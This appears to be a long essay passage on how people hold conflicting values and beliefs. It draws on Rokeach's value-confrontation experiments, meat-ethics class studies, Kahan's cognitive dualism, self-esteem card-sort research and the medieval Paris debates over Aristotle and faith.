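Rokeach told the students that this raised the question of whether opponents of civil rights wanted freedom only for themselves. He invited them to compare their own rankings with the table and to say how satisfied they were with what they found. A control group ranked the values but saw no tables and heard no interpretation.

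The session took well under an hour. Between 15 and 17 months later, the students who had been through it ranked equality more than two places higher on average than before, and freedom more than one place higher, while the control group had changed very little. Because there are only 18 places, other values must have moved down. The students had raised both equality and freedom above values the session never mentioned, rather than trading freedom for equality as a strict reading of the conflict might suggest.

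Students who had just heard that ranking equality low looks selfish could rank it higher next time without valuing it more, so Rokeach also looked at behaviour. A few months after the session, and again about a year later, the students received a letter from the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, the American civil rights organisation, inviting them to join for a dollar. Nothing in the letter connected it with the experiment. About a quarter of the students from the session responded to at least one letter, compared with about a tenth of the control group. This is some of the best evidence that showing people a conflict can change what they do, although most of the students who attended the session did not respond.

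### What moved the students

Rokeach thought that people change their values when they find that one contradicts their picture of themselves. A student who considers himself fair-minded sees that he has ranked equality eleventh among his values, is dissatisfied with himself, and moves it up. On this view, the conflict that matters is between his ranking and his self-respect, since ranking freedom above equality, or equality above freedom, is not inconsistent in itself.

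*Feedback of Information as a Determinant of Value Change* (McLellan, 1974) tested which parts of the session changed people's values. McLellan measured the values of 300 students. Three weeks later he assigned them to a control group or to one of four versions of the session, and four weeks after that he measured their values again. The full version gave students their own rankings, other students' rankings and the experimenter's interpretation. Each of the other three versions left out one of these.

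The session still worked when it left out the students' own rankings, presumably because they already knew roughly what they valued. But it produced no significant change in either value when it left out other students' rankings or the interpretation. McLellan concludes that it is hard to produce even the appearance of a change by suggestion alone, because one of the failed versions included the suggestion. That is a fair reply to the objection that the students were merely being polite, but it doesn't rule out social pressure, because the suggestion may work only when students also see other people's rankings.

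The version without the interpretation is the most relevant to compartmentalisation. These students had their own rankings and everyone else's in front of them, so they could have drawn the unflattering conclusion themselves, but on average they changed nothing. McLellan had expected this because he thought people defend themselves against noticing such inconsistencies and need somebody to point them out. A simpler explanation is that many of the students looked at the two columns of numbers and didn't see a conflict. Either way, having the relevant facts was not enough, just as it was not enough for the angler until a child asked him about the hook.

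It is also uncertain whether the method works for values in general. Rokeach believed that it did, but a later test at Michigan State tried the same form of argument with different content. One version replaced freedom with happiness and civil rights with labour unions, telling students that opponents of unions cared about happiness and neglected equality. It produced no change. Another version replaced only freedom with happiness. Students then valued equality more over the next six weeks, but their attitudes to civil rights did not become more favourable. An inconsistency seems to have changed students' values mainly when it made them ashamed. At an American university around 1970, most students would have minded looking selfish about race, but far fewer would have minded looking selfish about unions.

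### Television and later exercises

In 1979 Rokeach took the method to a much larger audience with *The Great American Values Test*, a half-hour television programme he produced with Sandra Ball-Rokeach and Joel Grube. Viewers learned how Americans ranked freedom and equality, and were asked what this showed about them. They were also encouraged to care more about the natural world. Stations broadcast the programme in one part of eastern Washington, but viewers in a comparable city nearby could not see it. Some weeks later, residents of both places received letters asking for donations to groups that opposed racism or sexism or protected the environment. People who had watched the programme without interruption gave several times as much as those who had not watched it.

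The comparison is weaker than the one in the student experiments, because viewers decided for themselves whether to watch. People who watched half an hour on the nation's values without answering the phone may well have been more likely to give to charity anyway. Comparing them with residents of the second city helps with this problem, but doesn't identify which of those residents would have watched to the end.

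More recent experiments tend to use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's circular scheme, which puts compatible values next to each other and opposed ones across the circle. In 2009 Gregory Maio and colleagues adapted Rokeach's method and found that when people came to rate one group of values as more important, they rated the opposite group as less important. This suggests that people's values are connected enough that changing one can affect others that nobody has mentioned. Sharon Arieli, Adam Grant and Lilach Sagiv reported in 2014 that a half-hour exercise, in which participants read about concern for others and wrote about why it mattered, raised the importance they gave it for at least four weeks. The writing task was similar to the essays on tuition fees, except that most participants already approved of what they were arguing for.

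A change in values that lasts a month or even a year may still be undone by later events. According to *Stability and Change in American Value Priorities, 1968-1981*, national surveys based on Rokeach's list showed that the order of Americans' values appeared remarkably stable over those years, but equality fell in the ranking more than any other value. Rokeach's students spent their twenties in that period, and his last measurements came too early to show whether they kept equality where they had moved it.

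### Philosophy classes and lunch receipts

For many years nobody had good evidence that a class in moral philosophy changes what students do. Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer tested this in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020). They assigned 1,332 students in four large classes to study either the ethics of eating meat or charitable giving. They chose meat partly because they expected students' opinions on it to be unsettled. Each group read a philosophy article, could watch a video, and spent 50 minutes in discussion.

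In a later questionnaire, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of the others. The researchers also obtained anonymised receipts from the campus restaurants and counted purchases of at least $4.99. An early report of the study, by Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2019), covers 5,981 purchases by 476 students. The share of purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45% among those who had studied meat and stayed at 52% in the other group. UC Riverside (2020), the researchers' university, also reports this comparison.

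Here the change of opinion is about large enough to account for the change of behaviour. If 14% of the students changed their minds and gave up meat on campus altogether, and they had been buying as much as everyone else, the share would fall by about 14% of 52, or roughly seven points. But it would fall by the same amount if every student skipped one in seven of their usual meat purchases. The totals therefore fit either a thorough revision by a few people or a slight adjustment by many who otherwise carried on as before.

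Some students also seem to have kept their opinions about meat separate from what they bought. In the charity group, 29% called factory-farmed meat unethical, yet the group bought meat more than half the time. If those 29% had all avoided meat, the rest would have had to choose it for nearly three quarters of their purchases. That is possible, but it seems more likely that some of the 29% still bought meat. They may have been compartmentalising or just weak-willed, or they may have assumed that the campus restaurants used better farms. Other students may have eased the conflict by changing a belief instead of their diet, like the meat-eater in FORRT's account.

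The early report also mentions that the two groups did not differ in their answers about charitable giving, although one had just spent a class on it. So a philosophy class does not always change students' opinions on the topic it covers. It may do so only when students haven't made up their minds, or when they can easily act on the conclusion, for example by choosing a different sandwich.

A second experiment by the same three researchers strengthens the case. In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023), 730 students read and discussed an argument for vegetarianism by the philosopher James Rachels, and half of them also watched footage from factory farms. The share who thought eating factory-farmed meat unethical rose from 37% before the class to 54% a few days after it, and 39% anonymously pledged to avoid such meat for 24 hours. Meat fell from 30% to 23% of their traceable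 campus purchases, while it held steady among students who had not taken the class. Faunalytics' piece of the same title calls the results surprisingly optimistic. It is less encouraging that fewer students made the pledge than thought eating factory-farmed meat unethical, since avoiding it for a day is a modest commitment.

Neither experiment provides much evidence about whether the change lasts, because the receipts cover only weeks. The best evidence on duration comes from a separate study by the economists Andrew Jalil, Joshua Tasoff and Arturo Vargas Bustamante. They gave American college students a single talk about how eating meat affects the climate and health, then tracked their meal purchases. Over three years, the students who heard the talk bought about 6% less meat than a control group, with no sign of a return to old habits. But such a talk mostly corrects beliefs about means.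 A student who already wanted a stable climate and a healthy heart could learn that beef was bad for both without revising any value. The reduction may also have continued out of habit after students stopped thinking about the reasons for it.

### Who minds a contradiction

People varied around these averages. McLellan also gave his students Lawrence Kohlberg's moral judgement interview, which sorts people into levels by how they reason about dilemmas. The students at the highest level had the most stable rankings during the experiment. Their ranking of equality also predicted their attitudes on race better than other students' rankings did, so their general values and particular opinions were more closely related. This is about the closest the experiments come to showing that integrated values last longer. But the evidence covers only a few weeks, and students who are good at explaining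 moral principles to an interviewer may also be good at giving consistent answers on a form.

In 1995 Robert Cialdini and colleagues published a questionnaire measuring how much people care about being consistent and appearing consistent. People with low scores did not show the usual effects of dissonance. If that is right, dissonance theory describes only some people's responses to inconsistency, and an angler with a low score could live with his divided week without suppressing anything.

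Cultures may differ in a similar way. Kaiping Peng and Richard Nisbett reported in 1999 that when students were given two seemingly contradictory research findings, Americans became more confident in the one they had found more plausible, while Chinese students gave both some credit. When asked about a quarrel between a mother and daughter, the Chinese students were also more likely to see both sides as partly right and partly at fault. This could be a willingness to leave a conflict open or a first step towards compromise, which would be a kind of integration.

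Much of the evidence on culture and dissonance comes from a different method, in which people rate some items, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. North Americans typically rate the chosen item higher and the rejected one lower than before. Japanese participants in a study by Heine and Lehman did not show this shift. Vaidis and colleagues cite this result among findings that people who define themselves through their relationships rationalise their choices less. Kitayama and colleagues later found that Japanese participants did justify their choices when something reminded them of other people, which suggests they cared about a different kind of inconsistency.

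The method has a flaw. First ratings are never exact, and someone who rates two records equally but picks one of them probably liked it slightly better all along. When he rates them again, the gap may just show that preference more accurately. *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance* cites such doubts as a reason to look for cultural differences instead in the tuition-fee data, which cover 3,822 students in 18 countries after exclusions. Vaidis and colleagues had already found that the effects did not vary significantly between laboratories, but they did not compare cultures. All the participants were university students, and students from different countries may resemble one another more than the wider populations of those countries do.

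## How long compartments last in one person

When McLellan gave students all the figures but left out the interpretation, they changed nothing, so a conflict that nobody points out may last for years. In the best-studied cases, a scientific fact conflicts with a religious or political commitment. For example, someone may value belonging to a community that rejects a scientific finding they need at work.

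The legal scholar Dan Kahan often uses the example of a Pakistani-born doctor in the United States who rejects human evolution at home, as a devout Muslim, but accepts it at work, as an oncologist. Kahan bases the example on interviews in *Muslims and evolution* (2013), for which Everhart and Hameed spoke to 23 doctors at a convention of Pakistani-American physicians. In a single conversation, each doctor said whether they accepted evolution, whether it was compatible with belief in Allah, and whether it played a part in medicine.

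| Do you accept evolution? | Doctors | Thought it relevant to medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 14 | 14 |
| No | 3 | 2 |
| Some other answer | 6 | 4 |

Only two of the 23 both rejected evolution and thought it relevant to medicine, and even they may not have contradicted themselves, since two of the three who rejected evolution thought that microbes could evolve. A doctor who believes that bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, but that God created humans separately, has limited the scope of the theory, so she can use it at work without contradicting what she says at home. Everhart and Hameed also describe a doctor who is closer to Kahan's example. He rejected evolution and thought that humans share genes with apes and bacteria, but said his religious beliefs prevented him from accepting that humans had evolved.

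Everhart and Hameed argue that many of the doctors judged evolution's usefulness separately from its religious meaning. That may be right, but the most common view, chosen by ten doctors, was that all species, including humans, evolved over millions of years while Allah guided the process. A neurologist said that evolution was how God had created the universe. *Muslims and evolution* is therefore better evidence that religious doctors can integrate their beliefs than that they keep them apart. *The importance of Evolutionary Medicine in developing countries* mentions a later sample of 43 Pakistani doctors and medical students, only six of whom thought that evolution contradicted belief in a god.

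### What people know and what they profess

Kahan's *Climate-Science Communication and the Measurement Problem* provides stronger evidence that people can know a scientific theory well and still reject it. About 2,000 Americans took an 18-question test of science comprehension, which covered basic facts, arithmetic and problems with a tempting wrong answer. One question asked whether human beings developed from earlier species of animals. Among people of average science comprehension, about 80% of the less religious answered correctly, compared with about 30% of the more religious.

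Better comprehension did not help the more religious group answer correctly on evolution. Kahan estimates that someone who scored in the top 1% on the whole test had about a 79% chance of solving a very hard problem about breast cancer screening. If that person was relatively religious, their chance of a correct answer on evolution was only about 23%.

The gap between religious and less religious people with the same level of comprehension disappeared when the question began "According to the theory of evolution". Kahan concludes that the original question mostly measures people's identity, and the reworded one measures what they know.

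This rules out ignorance as the main explanation, but it doesn't show that people are compartmentalising. An atheist can correctly explain what Catholics believe about the bread and wine at Mass without believing it in any setting. A religious person who answers the reworded question correctly is compartmentalising only if they also rely on the theory of evolution in some setting.

The test does suggest that knowledge alone rarely breaks down the separation. Kahan found the same with climate change. Fewer than 20% of conservative Republicans with average science comprehension said that humans were warming the planet, compared with nearly 80% of liberal Democrats. Yet most conservative Republicans knew that climate scientists expect coastal flooding. People who understood climate science best were the most divided by party over whether humans were causing the warming. Kahan cites similar results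 from biology classes, where students who rejected evolution could learn the theory without becoming more likely to say they believed it.

### Krista and the farmers

Kahan uses the term cognitive dualism for using opposing beliefs about the same thing for different but compatible purposes. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Cognitive dualism and beliefs as “dispositions to action”* describes an imaginary astrophysicist who assumes at work that physical laws determine everything, including what people do. At home she is proud of her children for working hard and furious with a friend's unfaithful spouse. Kahan denies that she contradicts herself. In his view, beliefs do not exist in the mind apart from what people do with them, and she can do astrophysics and be a good mother without one interfering with the other.

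The researcher Ronald Hermann interviewed Krista, a high school student in the American South, because she had a nearly perfect score on a test about evolution but rejected the idea that humans and apes share an ancestor. The Cultural Cognition Project's *The making of a Pakistani Veterinarian in Kentucky* recounts that she had tried accepting evolution for animals but not for people, and decided that this "doesn't work". She tutored other students in the subject and wanted to become a vet. When Hermann asked whether she would put evolution out of her mind after the course, she said no, because she liked animals too much. Her schoolmate Aidan said that he understood evolution but didn't believe it, and just blocked it out so that he would not fail.

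Aidan hardly needs a compartment, because he needs the theory only to pass exams and doesn't believe it in any setting. Krista seems to want to keep both commitments active. She also does fairly well on endorsement, since she had looked at the conflict, tried to integrate the two beliefs and chosen not to. But she was still at school. Kahan imagines her later as a vet who uses evolutionary biology to treat dogs during the week and goes to church on Sunday. That future is plausible, but it isn't evidence that her arrangement lasted.

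Farmers are further along in their careers. The Cultural Cognition Project's *So you want to meet the ‘Pakistani Dr’?* discusses a survey of 1,380 farmers in Mississippi, North Carolina, Texas and Wisconsin. Fewer than half in each state agreed that human activities are changing the climate, and only a quarter to a third or so thought science had proved that climate change was happening. The researchers also asked what climate change would lead farmers to do:

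| Likely effect of climate change | Believers who agreed | Disbelievers who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Farmers will grow a wider range of crops | 51% | 47% |
| Some farmers will go out of business | 50% | 47% |
| Farmers will buy more crop insurance | 56% | 45% |

Kahan adds that sceptical farmers are already changing how they plant and rotate crops. He infers that they accept climate change when farming and reject it when showing which side they are on. Some may, but a farmer can doubt that science has proved climate change and still prepare for it, just as he insures his barn without believing that it will burn down. He might also think that the climate is changing for natural reasons. These farmers would have one consistent view, and the survey can't distinguish them from farmers who hold two conflicting ones.

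### Why Kahan thinks this is reasonable

Kahan argues that people can have good reasons to form some beliefs by looking to their friends instead of the evidence. One farmer's opinion about global warming has almost no effect on the climate or on government policy, so he loses nothing if he is wrong. But if he disagrees with his neighbours about it, he could lose friends and customers. If he is wrong about next summer's rainfall, he would lose his crop, so he has every reason to follow the evidence when he chooses what to plant. This explains why someone might use different standards for the same subject. Kahan fully accepts that if everyone reasons like this, a democracy may fail to agree on evidence it needs to protect itself, even though no single person could have prevented this by changing their mind.

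His claim that there is no contradiction is less convincing. Suppose the farmer buys insurance because he expects more floods, then votes against a new flood barrier because he denies that floods will get worse. If a belief's purpose is part of what makes it that belief, his two expectations are about different things, and nobody can use one to show him that the other is wrong. But both are about whether the same fields will flood, so they can't both be right. Philosophers can argue that minds are fragmented without making this claim, by accepting that the beliefs conflict and explaining why a person seldom considers them together.

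In the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight*, Kahan says that he remains perplexed by the doctor and mentions simpler explanations. The doctor might reject only part of the theory, for example, or not mean what he says at home. Kahan wants researchers to test these explanations before anyone settles on one. The project's *What’s to explain?* quotes a more basic challenge from a correspondent named Kulkarni, who asks why we should expect people to be consistent at all. One answer, illustrated by the flood barrier, is that people can get by with inconsistent beliefs until a single decision depends on both.

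On Kahan's account, dualism fails when the purposes the two beliefs serve begin to interfere with each other. Krista might find that her church won't accept a vet who talks about evolution, or that her colleagues won't accept one who denies it. She told her interviewer that she would be upset if she had to choose. Kahan thinks the cause would be her social surroundings rather than her own mind. When rival groups treat a factual question as a test of loyalty, people have to take sides whenever it comes up. A teacher can cause the same trouble on a small scale by asking students to profess belief in evolution instead of explaining the theory.

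So other people largely determine how robust such a compartment is. Less pressure from them should help it survive, but may also help someone do without it. *Muslim undergraduate biology students' evolution acceptance in the United States* recommends telling Muslim students about Muslim scientists who study evolution, because role models who share their religious identity can help them accept evolution. A student who learns that she can be a good Muslim and accept evolution no longer has to keep the two apart. Neither outcome is certain, and Kahan does not follow individuals over time to see which is more common.

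### Seventeen disputed questions

Kahan also holds that people who reason well are better at defending the position their group favours. If so, opposing groups should disagree more on disputed questions the better their members reason. In *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication*, Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres tested this in two samples, of 691 and 1,018 people, on 17 topics Americans consider politically divisive, including vaccines, nuclear power and genetically modified food. They measured reasoning by how well people resisted tempting wrong answers, how open they were to evidence against their views, and how readily they mistook random nonsense for wisdom.

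Kahan's account predicts that better reasoning should go with more acceptance of a scientific claim in one party and less in the other. In the smaller sample, this did not happen for any of the 17 topics. In the larger one, it happened for three:

| Topic | Correlation with reasoning, Democrats | Correlation with reasoning, Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Global warming | +0.40 | −0.16 |
| Evolution | +0.27 | −0.15 |
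| The Big Bang | +0.21 | −0.21 |

Two parties, two samples and 17 topics gave 68 correlations. Better reasoners were more likely to accept the scientific position in 40 of them and less likely in only six. So on most disputed topics, people don't seem to use their intelligence to protect a political identity from the evidence. They may just know too little. Pennycook and colleagues found that basic scientific knowledge predicted people's views more consistently than their politics did.

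This shows that Kahan generalised too far, but it weakens his main examples less, because evolution and global warming are two of the three exceptions. Pennycook and colleagues also compared political parties, whereas Kahan compared more and less religious people on evolution. Pennycook and colleagues didn't test what happens when a question begins "According to the theory of evolution", so Kahan's result on that point stands.

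They also ran two experiments on climate change, with 808 and 911 participants after exclusions. Everyone rated six arguments, but the researchers told half the participants to view the information "through a political lens". Without this instruction, better reasoners were more divided by party, as Kahan would expect. The instruction should have strengthened that pattern, but it seemed to weaken it, marginally in the first experiment and clearly in the second. Kahan could reply that the best reasoners were already thinking politically and had little room to do so more. The instruction may also have made some of them notice that they were already thinking like partisans, and hold back.

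### Sorting cards about oneself

None of this research followed people from day to day. Psychologists who study how people think about themselves have done so, but they look at a different kind of division. In *Self-Structure and Self-Esteem Stability* (2007), Zeigler-Hill and Showers gave students 40 cards, each with a word or phrase on it, half positive (such as "outgoing" and "successful") and half negative (such as "irritable" and "unloved"). The students sorted the cards that described them into piles, one for each aspect of their lives, and could use a card more than once.

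One student sorted her qualities into piles for different parts of her life. Her piles for home, work, class and her sorority held only good qualities, and all her bad ones went into two others, for when she was with strangers and when she was stressed. Zeigler-Hill and Showers call this compartmentalised. Another student's piles were what they call integrative, with good and bad qualities mixed in nearly every one. With her family, for example, she was lovable and fun, but also irritable and tense.

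They measured the difference with a number called phi, which depends on how far the piles differ from what one would expect if the student ignored whether a quality was good or bad:

φ = √(χ²/N)

Here N is the number of cards used, counting repeats. χ² measures how far the counts of good and bad cards in each pile differ from those expected by chance. Each difference is squared and divided by the expected count, and the results are added. If a student sorts four good cards and four bad ones into two piles of four, one for herself with friends and one for herself before exams, the expected count is two good and two bad cards in each pile.

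| With friends | Before exams | χ² | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 good, 0 bad | 0 good, 4 bad | 8 | 1 |
| 3 good, 1 bad | 1 good, 3 bad | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 good, 2 bad | 2 good, 2 bad | 0 | 0 |

In the top row, each of the four counts differs from the expected count by two, so χ² is 4 × (2²/2) = 8 and φ is √(8/8) = 1. Students in the study averaged about 0.7, so most were closer to separating good and bad than to mixing them.

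After sorting their cards, the students kept diaries. One group of 127 rated their self-esteem every morning and evening for two weeks, and another group of 153 did so every evening for one week. The researchers analysed 109 students from the first group and 118 from the second. They excluded the rest mostly for missing too many entries or using too few negative cards. They measured the instability of each student's self-esteem by how much the ratings varied.

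Among students who generally had high self-esteem, the compartmentalised ones had less stable self-esteem than the integrative ones. Students with low self-esteem had unstable ratings however they sorted their cards. The diaries also recorded each day's events, and compartmentalised students reacted more to them. In the second group, each additional good event raised compartmentalised students' self-esteem by about 0.7 points, and each additional bad one lowered it by about 0.6. The average rating was about 80 out of 100, and a day with three more bad events than usual would lower a compartmentalised student's rating by less than two points. The first group used a different list of events, and each additional hassle lowered compartmentalised students' self-esteem by about two points. Integrative students showed no clear change in response to hassles or bad events in either group.

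### Left out of a ball game

Compartmentalised students might have had worse days in ways the diaries did not capture. To check this, Zeigler-Hill and Showers brought 138 students from the second group into the laboratory and gave them all much the same experience. Each student played a computer game in which they threw a ball to three other players, who they thought were students too but were controlled by a program. The program threw the ball to 63 students, chosen at random, about as often as chance would suggest. The other 75 received it twice near the start and then never again.

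Straight after the game, among students who had been left out, the compartmentalised ones reported lower self-esteem and felt more rejected than the integrative ones. Among students who received their share of throws, how they had sorted their cards made no difference. The difference between the left-out students had disappeared an hour later but was back at ten o'clock that night, even though the researchers had by then explained that the other players did not exist. Zeigler-Hill and Showers suggest that students may have felt better after an hour because they had just filled in questionnaires about themselves, which might have reminded them of their good qualities.

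The researchers randomly chose who was left out, but they could not assign how people thought about themselves. As they acknowledge, people with stronger emotions might come to sort their good and bad qualities into separate groups, or something else might cause both. Their result agrees with an earlier diary study by Rhodewalt and colleagues, which also linked compartmentalisation with unstable self-esteem, especially in narcissistic people. Showers and Zeigler-Hill (2007) similarly conclude in *Compartmentalization and Integration*, a review of this research, that compartmentalised people tend to have the highest self-esteem but may be vulnerable to instability, while integrative people think more moderately of themselves and may cope better with extreme stress.

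These studies measure good and bad beliefs about oneself, not conflicting values, so they apply to a divided angler only by analogy. A student can be warm with her friends and irritable before exams without inconsistency, whereas the angler's concern for trout counts against his sport. But both keep something unpleasant in a part of life they seldom think about. When something brings it to mind, they may have no good thoughts alongside it to soften the effect. An angler who never thinks about the trout's pain might therefore be more upset by a child's question about the hook than one who thinks about that pain a little every week.

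The studies show that students' feelings were unstable, but the researchers used only the initial card sort, so they could not tell whether students kept the same piles. A student might keep thinking of herself in the same divided way for years while her mood goes up and down. The closest evidence comes from earlier work, described by Zeigler-Hill and Showers, on how people think about their romantic partners. People who kept a partner's good and bad qualities apart tended to have a more positive attitude to the partner at first. But among people who began with a fairly positive view, those who compartmentalised were more likely to have split up a year later. They may have ignored faults that other couples had talked through, although the research does not establish this.

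### Viruses and witches

People can also keep two explanations of the same event for a long time. *Bewitchment, Biology, or Both* (2008) reports three studies of 366 children and adults from two Sesotho-speaking communities in South Africa, where both Western medicine and traditional healing were available. The children were aged 5, 7, 11 and 15. Most participants accepted biological explanations of illness, but many also accepted witchcraft as a cause. Those who believed in witchcraft were not simply ignorant of biology, and learning about biology did not replace the belief.

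People who accept both explanations do not always keep them apart. *Scientific and Folk Theories of Viral Transmission*, a study of beliefs about Covid-19 and the common cold, sets out several ways to combine them. Some people use each explanation for a different thing, for example by saying that witchcraft causes a disease that only looks like AIDS. Others mention both without connecting them, saying that someone fell ill from witchcraft and unprotected sex. Still others integrate the two into one account, in which a witch puts a person in the way of a virus. Someone who thinks this way uses biology to explain how her cousin caught the virus and witchcraft to explain why it was her cousin and not the neighbour.

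The psychologist Cristine Legare, who has reviewed more than 30 studies of people aged 5 to 75, thinks people commonly combine supernatural and scientific explanations. In UT Austin's *People Merge Supernatural and Scientific Beliefs When Reasoning With the Unknown* (2012), she says they do so in predictable ways as they learn about anything from God to atoms. *Interdisciplinary and Cross‐Cultural Perspectives on Explanatory Coexistence* (2015) extends this work to Tanna, an island in Vanuatu with no industry, using interviews about illness, death and human origins. More recently, *Medical diversity of migrants’ physical and mental health understandings* identified a group of 33 migrants, 18.4% of those surveyed, who strongly believed that gods influence health but also accepted magic and several medical explanations. Its questionnaire had only two items on the supernatural, and people's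 agreement with both kinds of explanation does not show when they use each.

Wolfgang Wagner and colleagues came closer to observing compartments in a study published in 2000. They asked educated people in Patna, India, about mental illness. People were more likely to mention traditional treatments when talking about family and private life, and they reasoned more like psychiatrists in public contexts. This is consistent with different settings bringing different beliefs to mind, although people may also have adjusted what they said to suit the setting.

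None of these studies followed the same people from childhood to adulthood. Researchers compared children with adults, who had grown up earlier and with different schooling. *A peaceful coexistence or an inevitable clash?*, from Science and Belief in Society, sets out plans for further research and calls the way such thinking develops over a lifetime "largely unknown".

Some evidence suggests that early beliefs can outlast many years of training. In 2012 Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel reported that adults took longer to judge scientific statements that clash with common intuitions, such as "the Earth revolves around the Sun", than similar statements that don't, such as "the Moon revolves around the Earth". In a 2009 study by Robert Goldberg and Sharon Thompson-Schill, even biology professors were slower to classify plants than animals as living things. But a professor who hesitates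 for a fraction of a second doesn't believe in any part of her life that plants are not alive.

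## Religious communities faced with new science

Researchers have rarely followed one person's divided beliefs for more than a few weeks, but the records of churches and universities document such divisions over centuries. Members of a religious community usually value loyalty to its revelation for its own sake, so a finding that contradicts the revelation threatens a value as well as a belief.

### What the Paris masters taught

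During the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, translators put most of Aristotle's works into Latin, along with those of his Greek and Arabic commentators. Aristotle argued that the world had always existed, whereas Christians believed that God had created it at a first moment. The arts faculty at Paris used Aristotle's books as textbooks, so its masters, including Siger of Brabant and Boethius of Dacia, had to explain arguments for conclusions that contradicted their faith.

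Boethius, a Dane who taught in the early 1270s, held that a specialist may grant or deny a claim only on the principles of his own science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Boethius of Dacia* (2020) compares this to keeping the rules of a formal debate. He applied it to the age of the world roughly as follows:

1. Physics starts from principles that people learn by observing nature. One of them is that every movement follows an earlier movement.
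2. On those principles there can't have been a first movement, so a physicist has to deny that the world began.
3. God can act outside natural causes, and physics takes no account of this.
4. The physicist's conclusion is therefore true if only natural causes are at work, and false without that condition.
5. Christians know by revelation that God did begin the world. They can say so without contradicting the physicist, who has shown only that nature could not have begun it.

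Bianchi (2017), in *From Pope Urban VIII to Bishop Étienne Tempier*, explains that Boethius took the distinction from Aristotle's logic. Someone can truthfully call Socrates white and also deny that he is white in some particular respect, such as his hair. Siger was similarly careful, writing that people should hold to the faith whenever they were in doubt, and that he was only discussing "natural things in a natural way" (*Double Truth, Theory of*).

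In this treatise, Boethius considered both claims together and limited the scope of one of them. He could have given the same explanation in a lecture room or a church, so he was not compartmentalising. Another master might have taught that the world is eternal and recited the creed in church without comparing the two, but nobody could tell that from his lecture notes.

### The condemnation of 1277

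On 7 March 1277 Étienne Tempier, the bishop of Paris, banned the teaching of 219 propositions. Anyone who taught or listened to them faced excommunication unless they turned themselves in within seven days. In his prologue, Tempier accused unnamed scholars in the arts faculty of saying that things were true according to philosophy but not according to the Catholic faith, "as if there were two contrary truths". Later writers called this the doctrine of double truth and attributed it to followers of Averroes, the twelfth-century Muslim commentator on Aristotle.

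Tempier's "as if" suggests that he was drawing out what he thought the scholars' words implied. Bianchi uses Tempier's article 90 to show how badly this could distort what they wrote. The article condemns the view that a natural philosopher must deny "without qualification" that the world began. It clearly comes from Boethius's treatise, but Boethius had written that the philosopher's conclusion is false when taken without qualification. Géza Sajó, who discovered the treatise and published it in 1954, at first thought he had found the source of double truth, but other medievalists soon persuaded him that he had not.

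Historians now agree that no known medieval author thought two contradictory statements could both be true, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Condemnation of 1277* (2003). When reason and faith conflicted, scholars generally accepted the position of faith as true. The historian Roland Hissette searched works by Siger, Boethius and three anonymous authors for the 219 condemned propositions, and could match only 79 with any probability. Many of those were quotations or paraphrases of other philosophers. A student may have said something cruder in a classroom, but no surviving text records it.

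Averroes had even less to do with the doctrine. He wrote in a treatise that "truth does not oppose truth", but Latin readers could not read it until the Renaissance. Boethius used Averroes's commentaries, as everybody did, but gave him no special authority.

After the condemnation, most arts masters went on distinguishing science from faith in less provocative words, though one owner of a manuscript of Boethius inked over a question about whether the first movement could be perpetual. In 1513 Pope Leo X and the Fifth Lateran Council declared that truth does not contradict truth and that any claim contrary to the faith is wholly false. They ordered philosophy teachers to refute the arguments for such claims as well as reject the conclusions.

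In 1633 the Church used that rule against Galileo, because he had published strong arguments that the earth moves and had not refuted them. Galileo had himself written several times that two truths cannot be contrary. He and his judges therefore wanted consistent beliefs, but disagreed about which belief to give up.

### Aquinas and Aristotle

Thomas Aquinas, a Dominican friar who taught theology in Paris during the same years, insisted on refuting philosophical arguments that led away from the faith. In *On the Unity of the Intellect* (1270), he attacked an unnamed opponent who said that reason compelled him to conclude that all humans share one intellect, but that he firmly held the opposite by faith. Aquinas replied that if reason really proves something, its opposite is impossible, so his opponent was implying that faith asks people to believe the impossible. Boethius could answer that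 a proof in physics holds only under physical assumptions, but Aquinas thought a Christian philosopher should also find the mistake in the argument.

Aquinas tried to do this with philosophical arguments. He argued that Aristotle had never taught that all people share a single intellect, and that a shared intellect could not explain how one particular man thinks. He also argued that nobody had proved either that the world is eternal or that it began, so only revelation could settle the question. Boethius came to nearly the same conclusion. Aquinas added to Aristotle's account of the soul where he thought it said too little. He agreed that the soul is what makes a body a living human being, but argued that it can also exist after the body dies, as Christian teaching requires.

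Aquinas combined values in a similar way. Aristotle had held that the best human life consists of virtue and contemplation. Aquinas accepted this life as an incomplete happiness that pointed towards the complete happiness of seeing God after death. Boethius also praised the philosopher's life, in a treatise that mentions the next life only once. One of Tempier's articles condemns the view that no way of life is more excellent than philosophy.

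Tempier's list of condemned opinions may have included some of Aquinas's, though historians dispute this. But the Church made Aquinas a saint in 1323, a later bishop of Paris lifted the condemnation in 1325 as far as it affected his teaching, and Pope Leo XIII recommended him as a model for Catholic philosophers in 1879. His synthesis has lasted 750 years, for most of that time with the support of a powerful institution. It held up less well when astronomers and physicists abandoned Aristotle's account of nature, because theologians who had explained doctrines in Aristotle's terms then had to work out which of those doctrines still made sense without his physics.

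### Barbour's four relations and Gould's two domains

The American physicist and theologian Ian Barbour sorted views about science and religion into four kinds in *Religion in an Age of Science* (1990):

- **Conflict.** Science and religion give rival answers to the same questions. Barbour put both biblical literalists and scientific materialists here.
- **Independence.** They ask different questions or use different kinds of language, so neither can refute the other.
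- **Dialogue.** They remain separate but have something to discuss, such as why the universe is orderly enough to study.
- **Integration.** Theologians revise some doctrines in the light of science, argue from nature to God, or build a single philosophy that covers both.

Barbour preferred dialogue and some forms of integration. Historians have objected that his scheme is too tidy, because the same person may think science and religion conflict over miracles but are independent in chemistry. The scheme also classifies what people say about the two, not how they came to think it. A believer who thinks they are independent may have reached that view by comparing them carefully.

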